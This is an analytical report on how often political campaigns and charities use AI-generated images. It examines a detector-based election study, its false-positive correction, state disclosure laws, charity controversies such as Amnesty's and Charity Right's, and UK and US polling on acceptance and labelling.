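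None of this was necessarily illegal. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, so an ad that ran in March or June before a November vote falls outside the ban. A bill to require AI disclosures in political ads passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that some campaigns label their AI ads voluntarily. Most state laws that require a label cover only materially deceptive content, often only close to an election, so an image of a vampire in a suit would not need one. The 73% of Wesleyan's ads with no label shows how often campaigns leave out a label, not how often they break the law, which would require checking each ad against its state's rules on the day it ran.

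### Counting with a detector

Gueorguieva and colleagues started with candidates rather than ads. They compiled a dataset of 12,977 people who ran in general elections for Congress, governor, state attorney general, state legislature or mayor between 2023 and 2025, keeping the top two by vote in each race. They then collected the campaign websites, X accounts and emails they could find, taking X posts from five months before election day to one month after.

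This produced 104,562 images from 1,906 of the candidates, so most people in the dataset contributed none. All but 464 of the images came from X. Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each image to GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's general multimodal models, and asked in effect whether AI had made it. They chose a widely available model because election officials and journalists would probably have to use something similar. It flagged 6.1% of the images, while the text detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 passages of campaign text. The share of images flagged was higher on campaign websites, at 10.5%, but the researchers had collected website images only from candidates whose text Pangram had already flagged, so that figure doesn't represent campaign websites in general.

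Very little of this material overlaps with the Wesleyan list. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied mostly unpaid posts and excluded video. They also excluded outside groups, which pay for much of American political advertising, including 77% of the advertising in the Texas Senate race in the two weeks to 11 October 2026. Their method would miss all of the Talarico videos, but it can find an unremarkable AI picture on a state legislator's account that no reporter would mention.

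The approach comes from *Synthetic Politics* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2024 presidential election. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues' summary, Chen's team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to examine images in ordinary users' X posts and classed roughly 12% as AI-generated. The AI images posted by the most prolific spreaders tended to draw more positive and less toxic replies. These findings are about the general public two years ago, though, and campaigns have more reason to be careful about what they post.

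### Correcting the 6.1%

Some of the flagged images will be real photographs, and some AI images will have gone unflagged, so 6.1% isn't the prevalence. If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct for them. Flags come partly from AI images that the detector catches and partly from other images that it gets wrong:

flagged share = (sensitivity × prevalence) + (false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

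Rearranging gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate).

The formula can be checked against the imaginary election office from the discussion of detectors. The office's detector had a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and it flagged 105 of 1,000 images, or 10.5%. The formula gives (10.5 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5) = 10%, which is correct, since 100 of the 1,000 images were AI-generated.

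To apply the formula to the campaign images, we need error rates for GPT-5.4-mini. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the model on 340 images from Chen's collection, half labelled as AI and half not. It agreed with the labels 78.3% of the time, missed AI images 16.5% of the time and wrongly flagged others 5.2% of the time. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 340 images, but the formula uses the error rate within each half. Doubling the two error rates gives a miss rate of 33% among the 170 AI images, for a sensitivity of 67%, and a false positive rate of 10.4% among the 170 others.

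Now put those in:

(6.1 − 10.4) ÷ (67 − 10.4) = −7.6%.

The share of AI images can't be negative, so at least one input must be wrong for this collection, most likely the false positive rate. The detector flagged 6.1% of the campaign images. Even if none of them were AI-generated, its false positive rate on them would be only 6.1%, so the true rate can't be higher than that and must be below the 10.4% from the test.

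Chance may have inflated the 10.4% figure, which represents only about 18 of 170 images. But its margin of error reaches down only to about 6% or 7%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. A better explanation is that the two sets of images differ. Chen's came from the general public arguing about a presidential election and presumably included many memes and doctored graphics that look artificial, while candidates post many photographs of themselves shaking hands. Some of the "errors" may also be images that GPT-5.4-mini classified correctly and Chen's data mislabeled.

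So the negative estimate means that the results of the only published test of this detector don't apply to the images the researchers ran it on, not that campaigns weren't using AI images. The prevalence estimate depends on a false positive rate that nobody has measured. The table gives the estimated prevalence for several possible rates, with sensitivity fixed at 67%.

| False positive rate on campaign images | Corrected prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
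|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 69% |
| 4% | 3.3% | 37% |
| 6% | 0.2% | 2% |

If the model made no false positives, about 9% of the images would be AI-generated. At a false-positive rate of 2%, false positives and missed AI images nearly cancel out, so the raw 6.1% is about right. The model's sensitivity is also uncertain, because the test images date from 2024, while some of the campaign images date from 2025 and came from newer generators. If the model caught fewer of those, the figures in the second column would rise. Yu and colleagues measured the error rates of general multimodal models on images from the wild, and these give a similar spread. The average model's rates would put the prevalence close to zero, and the best model's would put it near 8%.

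Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their estimates as a lower bound on actual use, partly because their detector missed more images than it wrongly flagged. That reasoning should hold in a test set where half the images are AI-generated. But when AI images are rare, false positives can outnumber misses, as they did for the imaginary election office, so the 6.1% could be too high.

Chen's 12% is similarly ambiguous. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that a human check of 2,000 images found a 6.5% false positive rate and a 1.6% false negative rate. If 6.5% is the share of ordinary images that the model wrongly flagged, the formula halves the estimate to 6%. If it is the share of flagged images that were ordinary, the estimate drops only to about 11%. The second reading seems more likely, because the 2,000 images are described as labelled AI.

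### Labels on the flagged images

Gueorguieva and colleagues also drew a random sample of 505 X posts with a flagged image. Two of the researchers checked the pictures and captions for any disclosure and found none from either the candidate or the platform.

The absence of labels has to be read with the same unknown false positive rate in mind, because a real photograph doesn't need a label. If the rate was 2%, about 350 of the 505 images were really AI-generated, and if it was 4%, about 185 were. Even with only 185, finding no labels would make it very unlikely that campaigns were labelling more than 2% of their AI images. The result would tell us nothing only if almost every flag was wrong. It is the study's most reliable finding, and it points to much less disclosure than Wesleyan's 27%. Some of that difference must come from the way Wesleyan finds its ads, and some from the medium. Unlike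 a candidate posting an AI-generated sunrise on X, an organisation that pays to put a fake of its opponent on television has lawyers and a broadcaster to think about.

The researchers searched the text of campaign websites for mentions of AI and read the results. One site included a disclosure that it contained AI content but did not specify which parts.

Spending reports were not much better, and an election office that relied on them to find AI images would miss nearly all of them. The team matched its candidates to reports filed with the federal government and with Massachusetts, Washington, Colorado and California, and found 129 who had declared spending on AI tools. Most had bought software for contacting voters or running the office, such as Prompt.io and Calltime AI. Only four had paid for tools that can produce images, graphics or similar media, including Midjourney and Canva. About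 half of the 129 had no detected AI content.

### Which campaigns use more

To compare campaigns, Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each one a score from 0 to 1, which they call magnitude. The image score is the share of images flagged, and the text score is the average of Pangram's AI scores, weighted by passage length. Magnitude is the average of these two scores, weighted by how many images and text passages the campaign produced. For example, a campaign with 40 images, four of them flagged, and 10 passages of text with an average score of 0.05 would have a magnitude of (0.8 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.09.

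The study compared 6,285 Democratic and Republican candidates for Congress and state legislatures, using a regression to hold party, funding, type of race and state law constant. The strongest pattern was that incumbents scored 0.014, or about 20%, lower than their challengers. The data don't support the explanation that challengers use more AI because it is cheap and they have less money. Campaigns with about $238,000 scored slightly higher, by 0.002, than those with about $20,000, and the effect of money was no different for incumbents and challengers. Perhaps incumbents have more real photographs of themselves at work, or more to lose from an embarrassing fake, but the study can't determine whether either explains the gap.

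False positives matter less for this gap than for the overall prevalence. If the detector wrongly flags the same share of everyone's images, both groups' scores rise together and the gap remains. The gap could be an artefact only if challengers post more of the kinds of images the detector wrongly flags, such as posters and bold graphics.

The same reasoning gives some support to the finding that scores rose between 2024 and 2025, from 0.057 to 0.076 in state house races and from 0.055 to 0.089 in state senate races. The US House figure more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.135, but that increase is weak evidence because only 12 people ran for the House in 2025, all in special elections.

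Republicans' magnitude scores were only 0.003 higher than Democrats', a relative difference of about 5%, whereas Wesleyan's list is 81% Republican. The two sources cover different material. Wesleyan's list leans towards visible, paid video from 2026, much of it attack ads and often from outside groups. The magnitude scores come from everyday text and pictures that candidates published themselves in earlier years. It's quite possible that both parties use AI about equally for routine material while Republicans are much more willing to air AI attacks. Neither figure alone measures the overall partisan gap in AI use.

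### Whether state laws make a difference

By the end of 2025, 26 states had passed laws banning deceptive AI content in elections or requiring labels on it. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates covered by such a law used less AI and found mixed results.

In the regression described above, candidates scored slightly higher in states with a law than in states without one, by 0.003 where the law requires disclosure and by 0.009 where it bans deceptive content. States where AI campaigning was already common may have passed laws sooner, and the laws themselves probably didn't raise the scores.

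To get round this problem, the researchers also used a two-way fixed effects model, which compares candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, while allowing for yearly changes that affected every state. Across all offices combined, they found no clear difference. The estimate was −0.018 on the model's transformed scale, with a margin of error from −0.059 to +0.023. The results for state offices and for mayors were also compatible with no effect. Only candidates for Congress showed a reduction, of 0.035, with a margin from −0.064 to −0.005.

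The congressional result is weaker than it looks. Nearly all the federal candidates in the dataset ran on the same day in November 2024, so each state either had a law in force for all of those candidates or had none. Comparing candidates in the same state before and after a law took effect therefore seems to require the House special elections, which involved 6 candidates in 2023 and 12 in 2025. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the differences are descriptive and not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

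There is also good reason to expect very little effect on this measure, because the detector does not distinguish between a forged speech, which most of the laws cover, and a generated picture of a farm, which they don't. A candidate could comply by giving up deepfakes entirely and still post as many AI images of farms as before.

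## What happened when charities and campaign groups used AI images?

Most evidence about AI images in charity advertising comes from individual campaigns that attracted attention, and campaigns are more likely to attract attention when they go wrong.

### Amnesty International's Colombian protesters

In April 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch marked the second anniversary of a mass protest in Colombia by posting AI images on Twitter. They showed riot police gripping a screaming girl who held a Colombian flag, according to PRIO. The police violence was real, and a UN report had found officers responsible for at least 28 deaths. The pictures were labelled "illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*.

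Critics objected anyway. PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’: Amnesty Deletes AI Images After Backlash* (2023) quotes the media scholar Roland Meyer, who supported the cause but thought that photorealistic illustrations blurred fact and fiction. He also said they devalued the work of photographers who had spent decades documenting abuses, and whose pictures had probably helped to train the software. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights video network WITNESS, worried that once a respected organisation publishes synthetic images of abuse, governments can more easily dismiss real videos as fake, leaving journalists to prove that they are real. A label on Amnesty's own pictures does not prevent this. Gregory was warning about what governments could do, and did not report that any had used these images in this way.

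Amnesty first defended the images. It said it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia, that many protesters had covered their faces out of fear, and that those who hadn't were still at risk. It also said it had not aimed for photorealism, which is hard to reconcile with Meyer's description. It then deleted the images, saying the criticism was distracting people from the victims, and promised not to use AI images again until it had a clear policy.

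### Charity Right's advertising test

Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals abroad, ran ads on Reddit that spring with unlabelled Midjourney images of children. Reddit users noticed a child with eyes of different colours, a girl with a moustache, and a hand missing a finger. PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023) quotes a user who didn't mind AI art but asked how donors could believe their money fed hungry children if the charity couldn't photograph any.

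Charity Right stayed out of the discussion until May, when it explained the ads in *AI vs Team* (2023). It had been testing them against photographs taken by its own staff. It left off the label to avoid influencing the result, and left some mistakes in the images to see whether they made a difference. The charity hoped AI could protect children's identities, save money and keep its photographers out of danger. It had expected some people to call the images fake, but reasoned that it already used illustrations and stock photographs of children. Afterwards it accepted that many commenters had suspected fraud because they expected a disclaimer.

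| | AI images | Staff photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 486,901 | 342,247 |
| Clicks | 723 | 815 |
| Click rate, as the charity published it | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Click rate, worked out from the counts | 0.15% | 0.24% |

The published click rate for the AI images doesn't match the counts. The AI images got about 12% fewer clicks per view than the photographs according to the published rates, but 38% fewer according to the counts. The charity also says each click on an AI ad cost only slightly more. With 38% fewer clicks per view and a similar price per view, each click would have cost about 60% more, so one of the counts may be a misprint.

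The photographs did better on either reading, but the images may not be the reason. Reddit showed the AI ads 42% more often, and its software may also have shown them to different kinds of people.

Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, gives a different account on SOFII, a website of fundraising case studies. Abbas says the test ran on Meta and that the two sets of images brought in almost identical revenue, but doesn't give the sums. The charity may have run a test on each platform, or one account may be wrong. Abbas also explains that the AI version of one scene came from prompts based on a staff photograph of a girl in Sudan. Using AI for that scene therefore didn't spare her from being photographed, although the charity needed the photograph for the comparison. Abbas writes that Charity Right now uses AI images for quick tests and for ads that introduce people to the charity, and keeps real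 photographs for stories meant to build long-term trust. Under that policy, a new supporter's first impression of the charity may well come from an AI image of a child.

### Plan International, WWF Denmark and the National Trust

*The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) lists Amnesty, Charity Right, the World Health Organization and the children's charity Plan International among the organisations that have used AI images in their marketing.

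The *AI Policy Objective* of its Canadian branch, Plan Canada, now forbids wholly AI-generated images of children and programme participants unless the vice-president for communications approves an exception. Major publications, such as the annual report, must repeat that the charity does not use AI to generate images. Staff must mark any AI-generated media, but only for internal tracking, and they can do so in the file's metadata. This rule alone would therefore not put a visible label on an image approved as an exception.

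In April 2025 the designer Nikolaj Lykke Viborg published "The Hidden Cost", a series of WWF ads made entirely in ChatGPT. One formed a gorilla's face out of cocoa powder to link chocolate to the loss of gorilla habitat. Viborg said he was testing whether AI could produce something like a real campaign, according to Famous Campaigns' *WWF Denmark highlights impact of consumerism on animal habitats* (2025). He made the ads on his own initiative and WWF Denmark then showed them on LinkedIn, according to *These 11 WWF Ads Were Created Entirely In ChatGPT* on the design blog Digital Synopsis.

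According to the University of East Anglia, commenters attacked WWF Denmark for promoting sustainability with energy-hungry tools, and some called it "ecocidal". The university's summary doesn't name the campaign, but it is probably this one. If so, the charity was blamed for pictures it had shared but not commissioned. Alenichev and colleagues note that some people argue AI images are better for the environment, because a charity that generates an image doesn't have to fly a photographer anywhere. That depends on what the charity would otherwise have done, since it could reuse a photograph it already owns without a flight or an AI tool.

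In October 2026, AI-generated ads inviting people to join the National Trust, which looks after historic houses and countryside in Britain, appeared on TikTok in the charity's name. The Trust says it never chose the AI images. It blamed an automated feature of TikTok's ad system in a LinkedIn reply quoted in Civil Society's *National Trust pauses TikTok ads after AI content ‘error’* (2026). The Trust paused all its TikTok ads while it investigated.

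That explanation is the charity's own, but marketing professionals found it plausible. Harri Brown, who co-founded a TikTok agency, told advertisers to switch off a setting that adds newly generated material to a running campaign. Charlotte Anstee, a digital marketer, said the Trust's head office had previously told staff who run its local accounts that AI was banned. If so, the ban failed because a supplier's software made the images, and a charity can't label an ad it doesn't know about. Alex Pollard, who runs a media company, pointed out that the Trust has one of the country's finest photo libraries, so it had little to gain from synthetic pictures.

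### Two campaigns that a critic praised

Gareth Benest of the International Broadcasting Trust opposes charities using AI stock images, but in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (2025), he calls two campaigns excellent examples of the technology used carefully and openly.

WWF UK's 2023 exhibition "Future of Nature" used AI to paint British landscapes in the style of Romantic art, including a burning ancient woodland dated 2034 and a green landscape full of renewable energy dated 2075. Each image appeared beside a description of the real threats to its subject, and WWF (2023) told the public that the paintings "are not real" but showed genuine possibilities.

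Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope", which opened at the Saatchi Gallery in London in 2024, looked much more like photography. The charity worked with ten people who had incurable secondary breast cancer, and each chose a moment they hoped to live to see. One wanted to hire a bus and sing "Summer Holiday" with her family. The photographer Jillian Edelstein took portraits of the participants, and a studio trained AI models on the portraits to produce the future scenes in her style. Houston (2024) reported in the trade magazine The Drum that the team deliberately kept a photographer on the project, which ran from the previous summer until March. Breast Cancer Now's *Making the Gallery of Hope* discloses that the pictures combine photography and AI.

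Openness about using AI can't be the whole reason these campaigns fared better than Amnesty's, because Amnesty also labelled its images. Both campaigns mostly showed the future, which can't be photographed, so their images were not replacing evidence. Amnesty's images showed a kind of violence that had really happened and that photographers had taken considerable risks to document. The people in "Gallery of Hope" had also agreed to appear and chosen what they would be shown doing, whereas Amnesty's invented protesters could not consent.

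Benest's praise is one specialist's opinion and doesn't show how donors reacted. He adds that both projects needed a lot of money and expertise, which is a problem for charities that use AI to save money.

### What the comments on AI campaigns show

*Artificial Authenticity*, a University of East Anglia report by David Girling and Deborah Adesina, is the broadest attempt to study how the public reacts. The most common themes among its 171 images were poverty (51), the environment (35) and human rights (32). Organisations had captioned 85% of the images as AI-generated.

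Girling and Adesina also read more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. They classed 141 as about AI ethics and authenticity, 122 as criticism of technique and visual quality, and 80 as engaging with the cause. These total 343, so the university's summary does not account for at least 58 comments. Girling and Adesina conclude that AI displaces discussion of the cause, and that labels did not protect organisations from a backlash.

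The comments are a poor guide to what the public thinks. Someone who scrolls past an ad, or gives £10, usually writes nothing. Charity Right's AI images appeared on screens nearly half a million times, while the argument about them took place in a few Reddit threads. The university says that "donors" often reject synthetic images, but people commenting in a public thread may never have given to the charity.

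The choice of threads could also have shaped the result. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) explains that the comments came from public social media threads where people had shared the AI images. One prominent thread about Charity Right opened by asking whether the charity had used AI. If the sample included threads like that, the opening question would help explain why commenters on undisclosed campaigns took what the university calls an "investigative tone".

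The researchers would need comments on similar campaigns with real photographs to show that AI drew the discussion away from the cause. The university reports no such comparison. Perhaps only a fifth of comments on any charity appeal discuss the cause, while the rest complain about chief executives' pay or intrusive photography. The share could equally be much higher for appeals with photographs, which would make the finding important.

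The claim about labels also needs a comparison between labelled and unlabelled AI images. If 85 of 100 AI images had labels, and labels halved the chance of a backlash from 40% to 20%, then 17 labelled and 6 unlabelled images would cause a backlash. A researcher who looked only at those 23 images would find labels on about three-quarters of them and might conclude that labels were useless, even though they had halved the risk.

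The study supports the claim that labelled images can still draw criticism, which Amnesty's case had already shown. The reported figures don't establish Bond's stronger claim to its members that labelling "did not help much". Bond also advises that images resembling photographs generate the most backlash. The figures don't establish this either, because photorealistic images made up most of the collection and would attract most of the criticism even if viewers disliked every style equally. The advice may still be right, and it fits the contrast between Amnesty's pictures and WWF UK's paintings.

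Charities in general probably label less than 85% of their AI images. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports a survey of 116 people and interviews with eleven charity communications staff. More than half of those using AI images were not labelling them, and 94% were unclear about what they had to disclose. Bracegirdle runs a film company that works only for charities, so she has a commercial interest in real footage, and 116 people can't represent the whole sector. But the East Anglia collection is also biased, towards labelled images, because a caption makes an AI image easier to find, just as disclaimers helped the Wesleyan team find election ads. It also counts images rather than charities, so a few organisations that label everything could account for much of the 85%.

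### Old stereotypes in new pictures

The longest-running ethical objection to these images concerns the people they supposedly show. "Poverty porn" is a critics' term for pictures that emphasise "individual suffering and nudity for a visceral effect", as *Assembling a global health image* defines it. Many charities have spent years trying to stop using such pictures. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) warn of "poverty porn 2.0" in the subtitle of their Lancet Global Health comment, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*.

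Alenichev and colleagues had set out the reasoning a year earlier in BMJ Global Health. Developers train image generators on millions of existing pictures. For decades, Western films, tourist brochures and aid appeals have shown Africa as a place of wildlife, unspoiled villages and helpless children awaiting rescue, so generators trained on those pictures will predictably reproduce the same stereotypes. When the researchers asked Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa", one result showed an elephant as the doctor. They doubt that cleaning up the data would help for long, because it would hide the real photographs and the history behind the problem.

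The Midjourney example is weak evidence by itself. It comes from a 2023 version of the software, and the prompt already half describes a rescue scene. A charity could ask for something else. But charities do seem to ask for images of poverty, judging by the 51 in the East Anglia collection. Benest also describes stock-image sites that offer AI pictures of skeletal infants and grateful African children in the arms of white volunteers. The sites clearly label these pictures as AI, so buyers know how they were made.

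Charities mainly argue that AI images let them avoid photographing vulnerable people. Amnesty made this argument about Colombian protesters, and it was the most common reason Bracegirdle's respondents gave, particularly those who work with children or survivors of abuse. Some commenters in the East Anglia study welcomed AI for the same reason. Bracegirdle replies that an AI image replaces the real person with a composite of old and possibly biased pictures, rather than protecting them.

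Both sides have a point because they are talking about different harms. An AI-generated image protects a survivor of abuse from being recognised by her attacker, if the charity would otherwise have used her photograph. But it can still teach viewers that people like her are helpless, which harms the whole group. Benest rejects the idea that a fake picture exploits nobody, because he believes it objectifies the communities it is supposed to represent, whether or not the person in it exists.

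Privacy also doesn't explain why the replacement has to look like a photograph, since a drawing would hide a protester's face equally well. Bracegirdle accepts that abstract illustrations carry very little risk. A charity that wants a photographic look presumably wants the emotional force of a photograph, which comes largely from the viewer's belief that the scene took place.

AI editing complicates the privacy argument. Bracegirdle found charities using AI to widen photographs, adjust lighting or remove backgrounds without thinking of this as AI use. The people in those photographs had agreed to a particular use of their picture, but almost certainly not to staff uploading it to software whose maker might use it for training.

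### Whether a charity must show real people

Some charities refuse AI images because they regard their photographs as testimony. Mark Hann explains the position of the Dutch peacebuilding organisation Mensen met een Missie in *The ethics of using AI imagery*. Its communications officer, Esther Pordon, asks how donors can trust that their money makes a real difference if the images aren't real. Andrew Okello, a Ugandan photographer who works with the organisation, says AI images isolate the real people its programmes serve.

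Pordon's question is the one the Reddit user put to Charity Right. The charity's comparison with stock photographs is partly fair, because a stock picture of a hungry child doesn't show a child the charity has fed either, and donors have tolerated stock pictures for years. But photographs of a charity's own school kitchens give donors at least some evidence that the kitchens exist, which neither stock pictures nor AI images do.

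Alenichev argues that photographs are not neutral records either. In a discussion that Sadki (2026) describes, he played devil's advocate against the popular demand that charities publish their AI prompts. He said that photographers in global health have always worked from a brief, and that for decades they have acted as a "generative engine", producing pictures modelled on earlier ones. If charities should publish their prompts, arguably they should publish their photography briefs too. He told Hann that the aim should be truthfulness, meaning attention to the people and realities being shown, because framing and timing make absolute truth impossible. He worries that the sector produces "marketing in the style of photojournalism", a criticism that applies to staged photographs as well as generated images.

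This argument weakens the distinction between photographs and AI images but doesn't eliminate it. A photographer with a bad brief still has to meet the child, who can refuse to pose, and anyone else present can say that the picture is misleading, whereas an AI-generated image has no subject or witnesses who could object.

Hann reports that Alenichev praised a project, apparently the Australian one about offshore detention, in which artists worked with refugees to reconstruct their experiences through AI images. But he said such projects are slow and expensive, and doubted that anyone could represent people responsibly if the goal was "to cut corners and save money". "Gallery of Hope" fits his description of slow, expensive projects, since it took months and employed a well-known photographer.

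A small organisation in the Global South with no photography budget may realistically have to choose between a cheap AI image and no picture at all. Hann concedes that it could be high-handed to tell such groups that AI images are inherently wrong, especially when pictures of hardship can bring in more donations. Local staff are also better placed than a distant head office to notice when a generated village looks nothing like the real one, but they may still use the image. Alenichev and colleagues point out that some African organisations already act out stereotypes because tourists and international partners expect them, and a group that depends on foreign donors has the same reason to choose the picture those donors recognise.

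## What do people say in surveys about AI images in campaigns?

Polls reach people who would scroll past a charity's AI image as well as those who feel strongly enough to comment on it. Most polls on this subject cover British charities or American elections, and in most of them more people object to AI images than accept them. The margin depends heavily on exactly what the pollster describes.

### Charities

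The polling company YouGov gave 2,097 people in the UK a list of ways a charity might use generative AI and asked whether each was acceptable. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reported the results on 20 November.

| What the charity uses AI for | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional stories or images showing the types of people it helps | 69% | 12% |
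| Donation appeals personalised from a donor's previous giving | 59% | 14% |
| Videos using AI-generated content | 58% | 16% |
| Social media posts and website content | 47% | 26% |
| Stories based on real people's experiences, with someone checking the content | 44% | 31% |
| Summaries of research for staff and volunteers | 32% | 42% |

In YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 45% objected to charities using AI to draft emails or images for fundraising campaigns, and the same share objected to chatbots that help answer public enquiries. None of the uses won majority approval. Only 42% approved of even research summaries, which donors would never see.

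Some of the hostility is towards AI in general, and some has nothing to do with images. A personalised appeal was about as unpopular as an AI video, even though it need not contain an image. YouGov's interpretation is that people resist AI most where it affects how charities target donors or portray the people they help.

The 25-point gap between fictional stories and stories based on real experiences may not mean that people mind invention more than they mind AI, because the two descriptions also differ in other ways. The real-experience version promises that someone will check the content, and it doesn't mention images. YouGov would have had to vary one difference at a time to show which of them caused the gap.

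The 45% figure for fundraising emails or images is puzzling next to the 69%. A picture generated for a hunger charity's appeal will quite often show a hungry child who doesn't exist, which is what 69% rejected. Perhaps "drafting" suggested that a person would finish the job, or perhaps respondents were thinking of the emails. Either way, many respondents who object to an invented beneficiary don't think of one unless the pollster mentions it.

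Another survey eleven months earlier, in December 2025, found much more tolerance. CharityTracker asked 3,000 UK adults about charities' use of AI, and 40% found AI-generated images or videos acceptable while 31% found them unacceptable, according to Civil Society's *Public attitudes split on charities’ AI use, survey finds* (2026). The difference between the surveys doesn't necessarily mean that the British turned against AI images during 2026.

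The other results in the two surveys make that doubtful. Ethical Marketing News' *Charities risk losing public trust if AI helps decide who gets support* reports that 30% of CharityTracker's respondents found it unacceptable to use AI to answer enquiries, compared with 45% of YouGov's. That is a 15-point gap even though no image was involved. It could reflect a real change in mood, a different panel or different answer options. The gap on fundraising emails or images, 45% against 31%, is about the same size. Only the larger gaps, 27 points for videos and 38 for fictional beneficiaries, need an explanation specific to images, and the word "fictional" is an obvious possible reason for the second.

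The Charities Aid Foundation asked 1,031 people to weigh the opportunities of charities using AI against the risks. Civil Society's *British public split on charities using AI, survey finds* (2024) reported that 30% thought the opportunities were greater, 25% thought the risks were greater, and 37% thought them equal. These results aren't about images, so this older poll can't help establish a trend.

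CharityTracker also found that 50% of respondents wanted charities to tell people clearly when they use AI. Support for labels is much higher in American election polls, but this doesn't show that the British care less, because CharityTracker seems to have offered disclosure as one of several safeguards to choose from. People are less likely to tick an item on a list than to say yes to a direct question.

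There is less evidence on American donors. The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* describes a December 2025 survey of more than 1,500 US adults for Give.org, a charity monitor. Only 7% of donors said that AI summaries had influenced their choices, but the question concerned written summaries, not AI-generated photographs. Among donors who seek information before giving, 54% said charities' own websites influenced them most or among the most, and 39% named independent monitors. AI images on a charity's website are therefore likely to be seen by people who are checking whether to trust it.

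### Voters

*Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a poll of 1,568 likely American voters for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). About 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Even with a notice disclosing the AI, 93% said it was unacceptable.

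The notice made little difference to the other uses either. With disclosure, the share of voters who called an AI voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate unacceptable fell from 84% to 80%, and the share for fundraising emails and texts fell from 51% to 46%. Julie Sweet of the AAPC told Greenwood that voters think AI is fine for back-office work and worry more as it becomes a tool of deception. The order of the results supports her, but about half of voters rejected AI-written fundraising messages, which suggests that many are uneasy about back-office uses too.

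People are keen on labels, even if disclosure barely makes a fake more acceptable. Three pollsters asked about labels in 2026, in different words, and got similar answers.

- In February the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about requiring publicly distributed deepfakes to carry "a label that states that it is not real and was generated by AI". Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) gives support as 86%.
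- In May Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether a campaign should have to disclose using AI to "write, edit, or generate campaign messages". In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% answered "yes, always". Another 9.9% wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8.0% only for misleading content.
- In September Catawba College and YouGov found 85% in favour of labels or disclaimers on AI-generated political content, according to Bitzer (2026), in *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust*.

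Most people surveyed also support bans. In the Maryland survey, 82% agreed with a proposal to stop campaigns and political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, from putting deepfakes in their ads. In the Catawba poll, 85% would make it illegal to distribute AI content that falsely shows a candidate or election official saying or doing something.

At least 68% of the Maryland sample must have backed both the ban on deepfakes in campaign ads and the labelling rule, since the two proposals had 86% and 82% support. A ban would leave no deepfakes in those ads to label, but backing both isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the labelling rule would also cover fakes outside politics, and someone might want a label as second best. Support for labels therefore doesn't show that people would settle for them. The AAPC Foundation's question, which added a notice to the same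 fake, is better evidence, and it suggests that they wouldn't.

In a Verasight survey, about 45% of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they discovered that the campaign had used AI to write its website, advertising materials and canvassing scripts. Another 11% said they would be more likely to, and 44% said neither. The question was about writing, so it doesn't measure how people would react to AI images. The candidate and party were also unnamed, and voters may find it much easier to withdraw support from an unnamed candidate than from one in a party they have long backed.

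*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research published in October. Surveys have trouble measuring this because someone whom an AI ad fooled completely doesn't know it and will answer no, while someone who heard that voters were falling for fakes may answer yes based on a vague memory. The 43% could therefore be too high or too low, and is best read as a measure of how unsure voters feel.

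In a Marist University poll in March, 85% of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). In the Catawba poll, 74% said they would worry at least somewhat that a lifelike video of a candidate saying something controversial was fake. That worry would also help a candidate dismiss a damaging but genuine video as fake.

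### The consultants who make the ads

In March 2026 the AAPC surveyed 213 of its members, who would decide whether to use such images. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) gives the wording of its examples. In one, an AI tool generated realistic audio of a candidate reading a quote the candidate had given to a newspaper but never recorded. In another, a campaign invented voter testimonials, with AI-generated text and faces, and presented them as "typical supporters". The AAPC asked about each example with and without disclosure in the ad.

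| Use of AI | Who judged it | Objected, no disclosure | Objected, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of an opponent saying something never said | Voters | 95% | 93% |
| Voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | Voters | 84% | 80% |
| Audio of a candidate's real printed quote | Consultants | 76% | 40% |
| Invented voter testimonials | Consultants | 91% | 69% |

Disclosure made a much bigger difference to consultants than to voters. With a notice, consultants' objections to the recreated quote fell by 36 points, and 48% called it ethical. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the AAPC asked its members whether a use was ethical, its foundation asked voters whether it was acceptable, and the two groups judged different examples. Still, voters seem to think that putting "AI-generated" in the corner of a fake of an opponent hardly matters.

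The invented testimonials are the closest American equivalent to YouGov's fictional beneficiaries, because both use a made-up person to vouch for something the audience can't check. Even with disclosure, 69% of the consultants thought the testimonials unethical, which matches YouGov's 69% only by coincidence.

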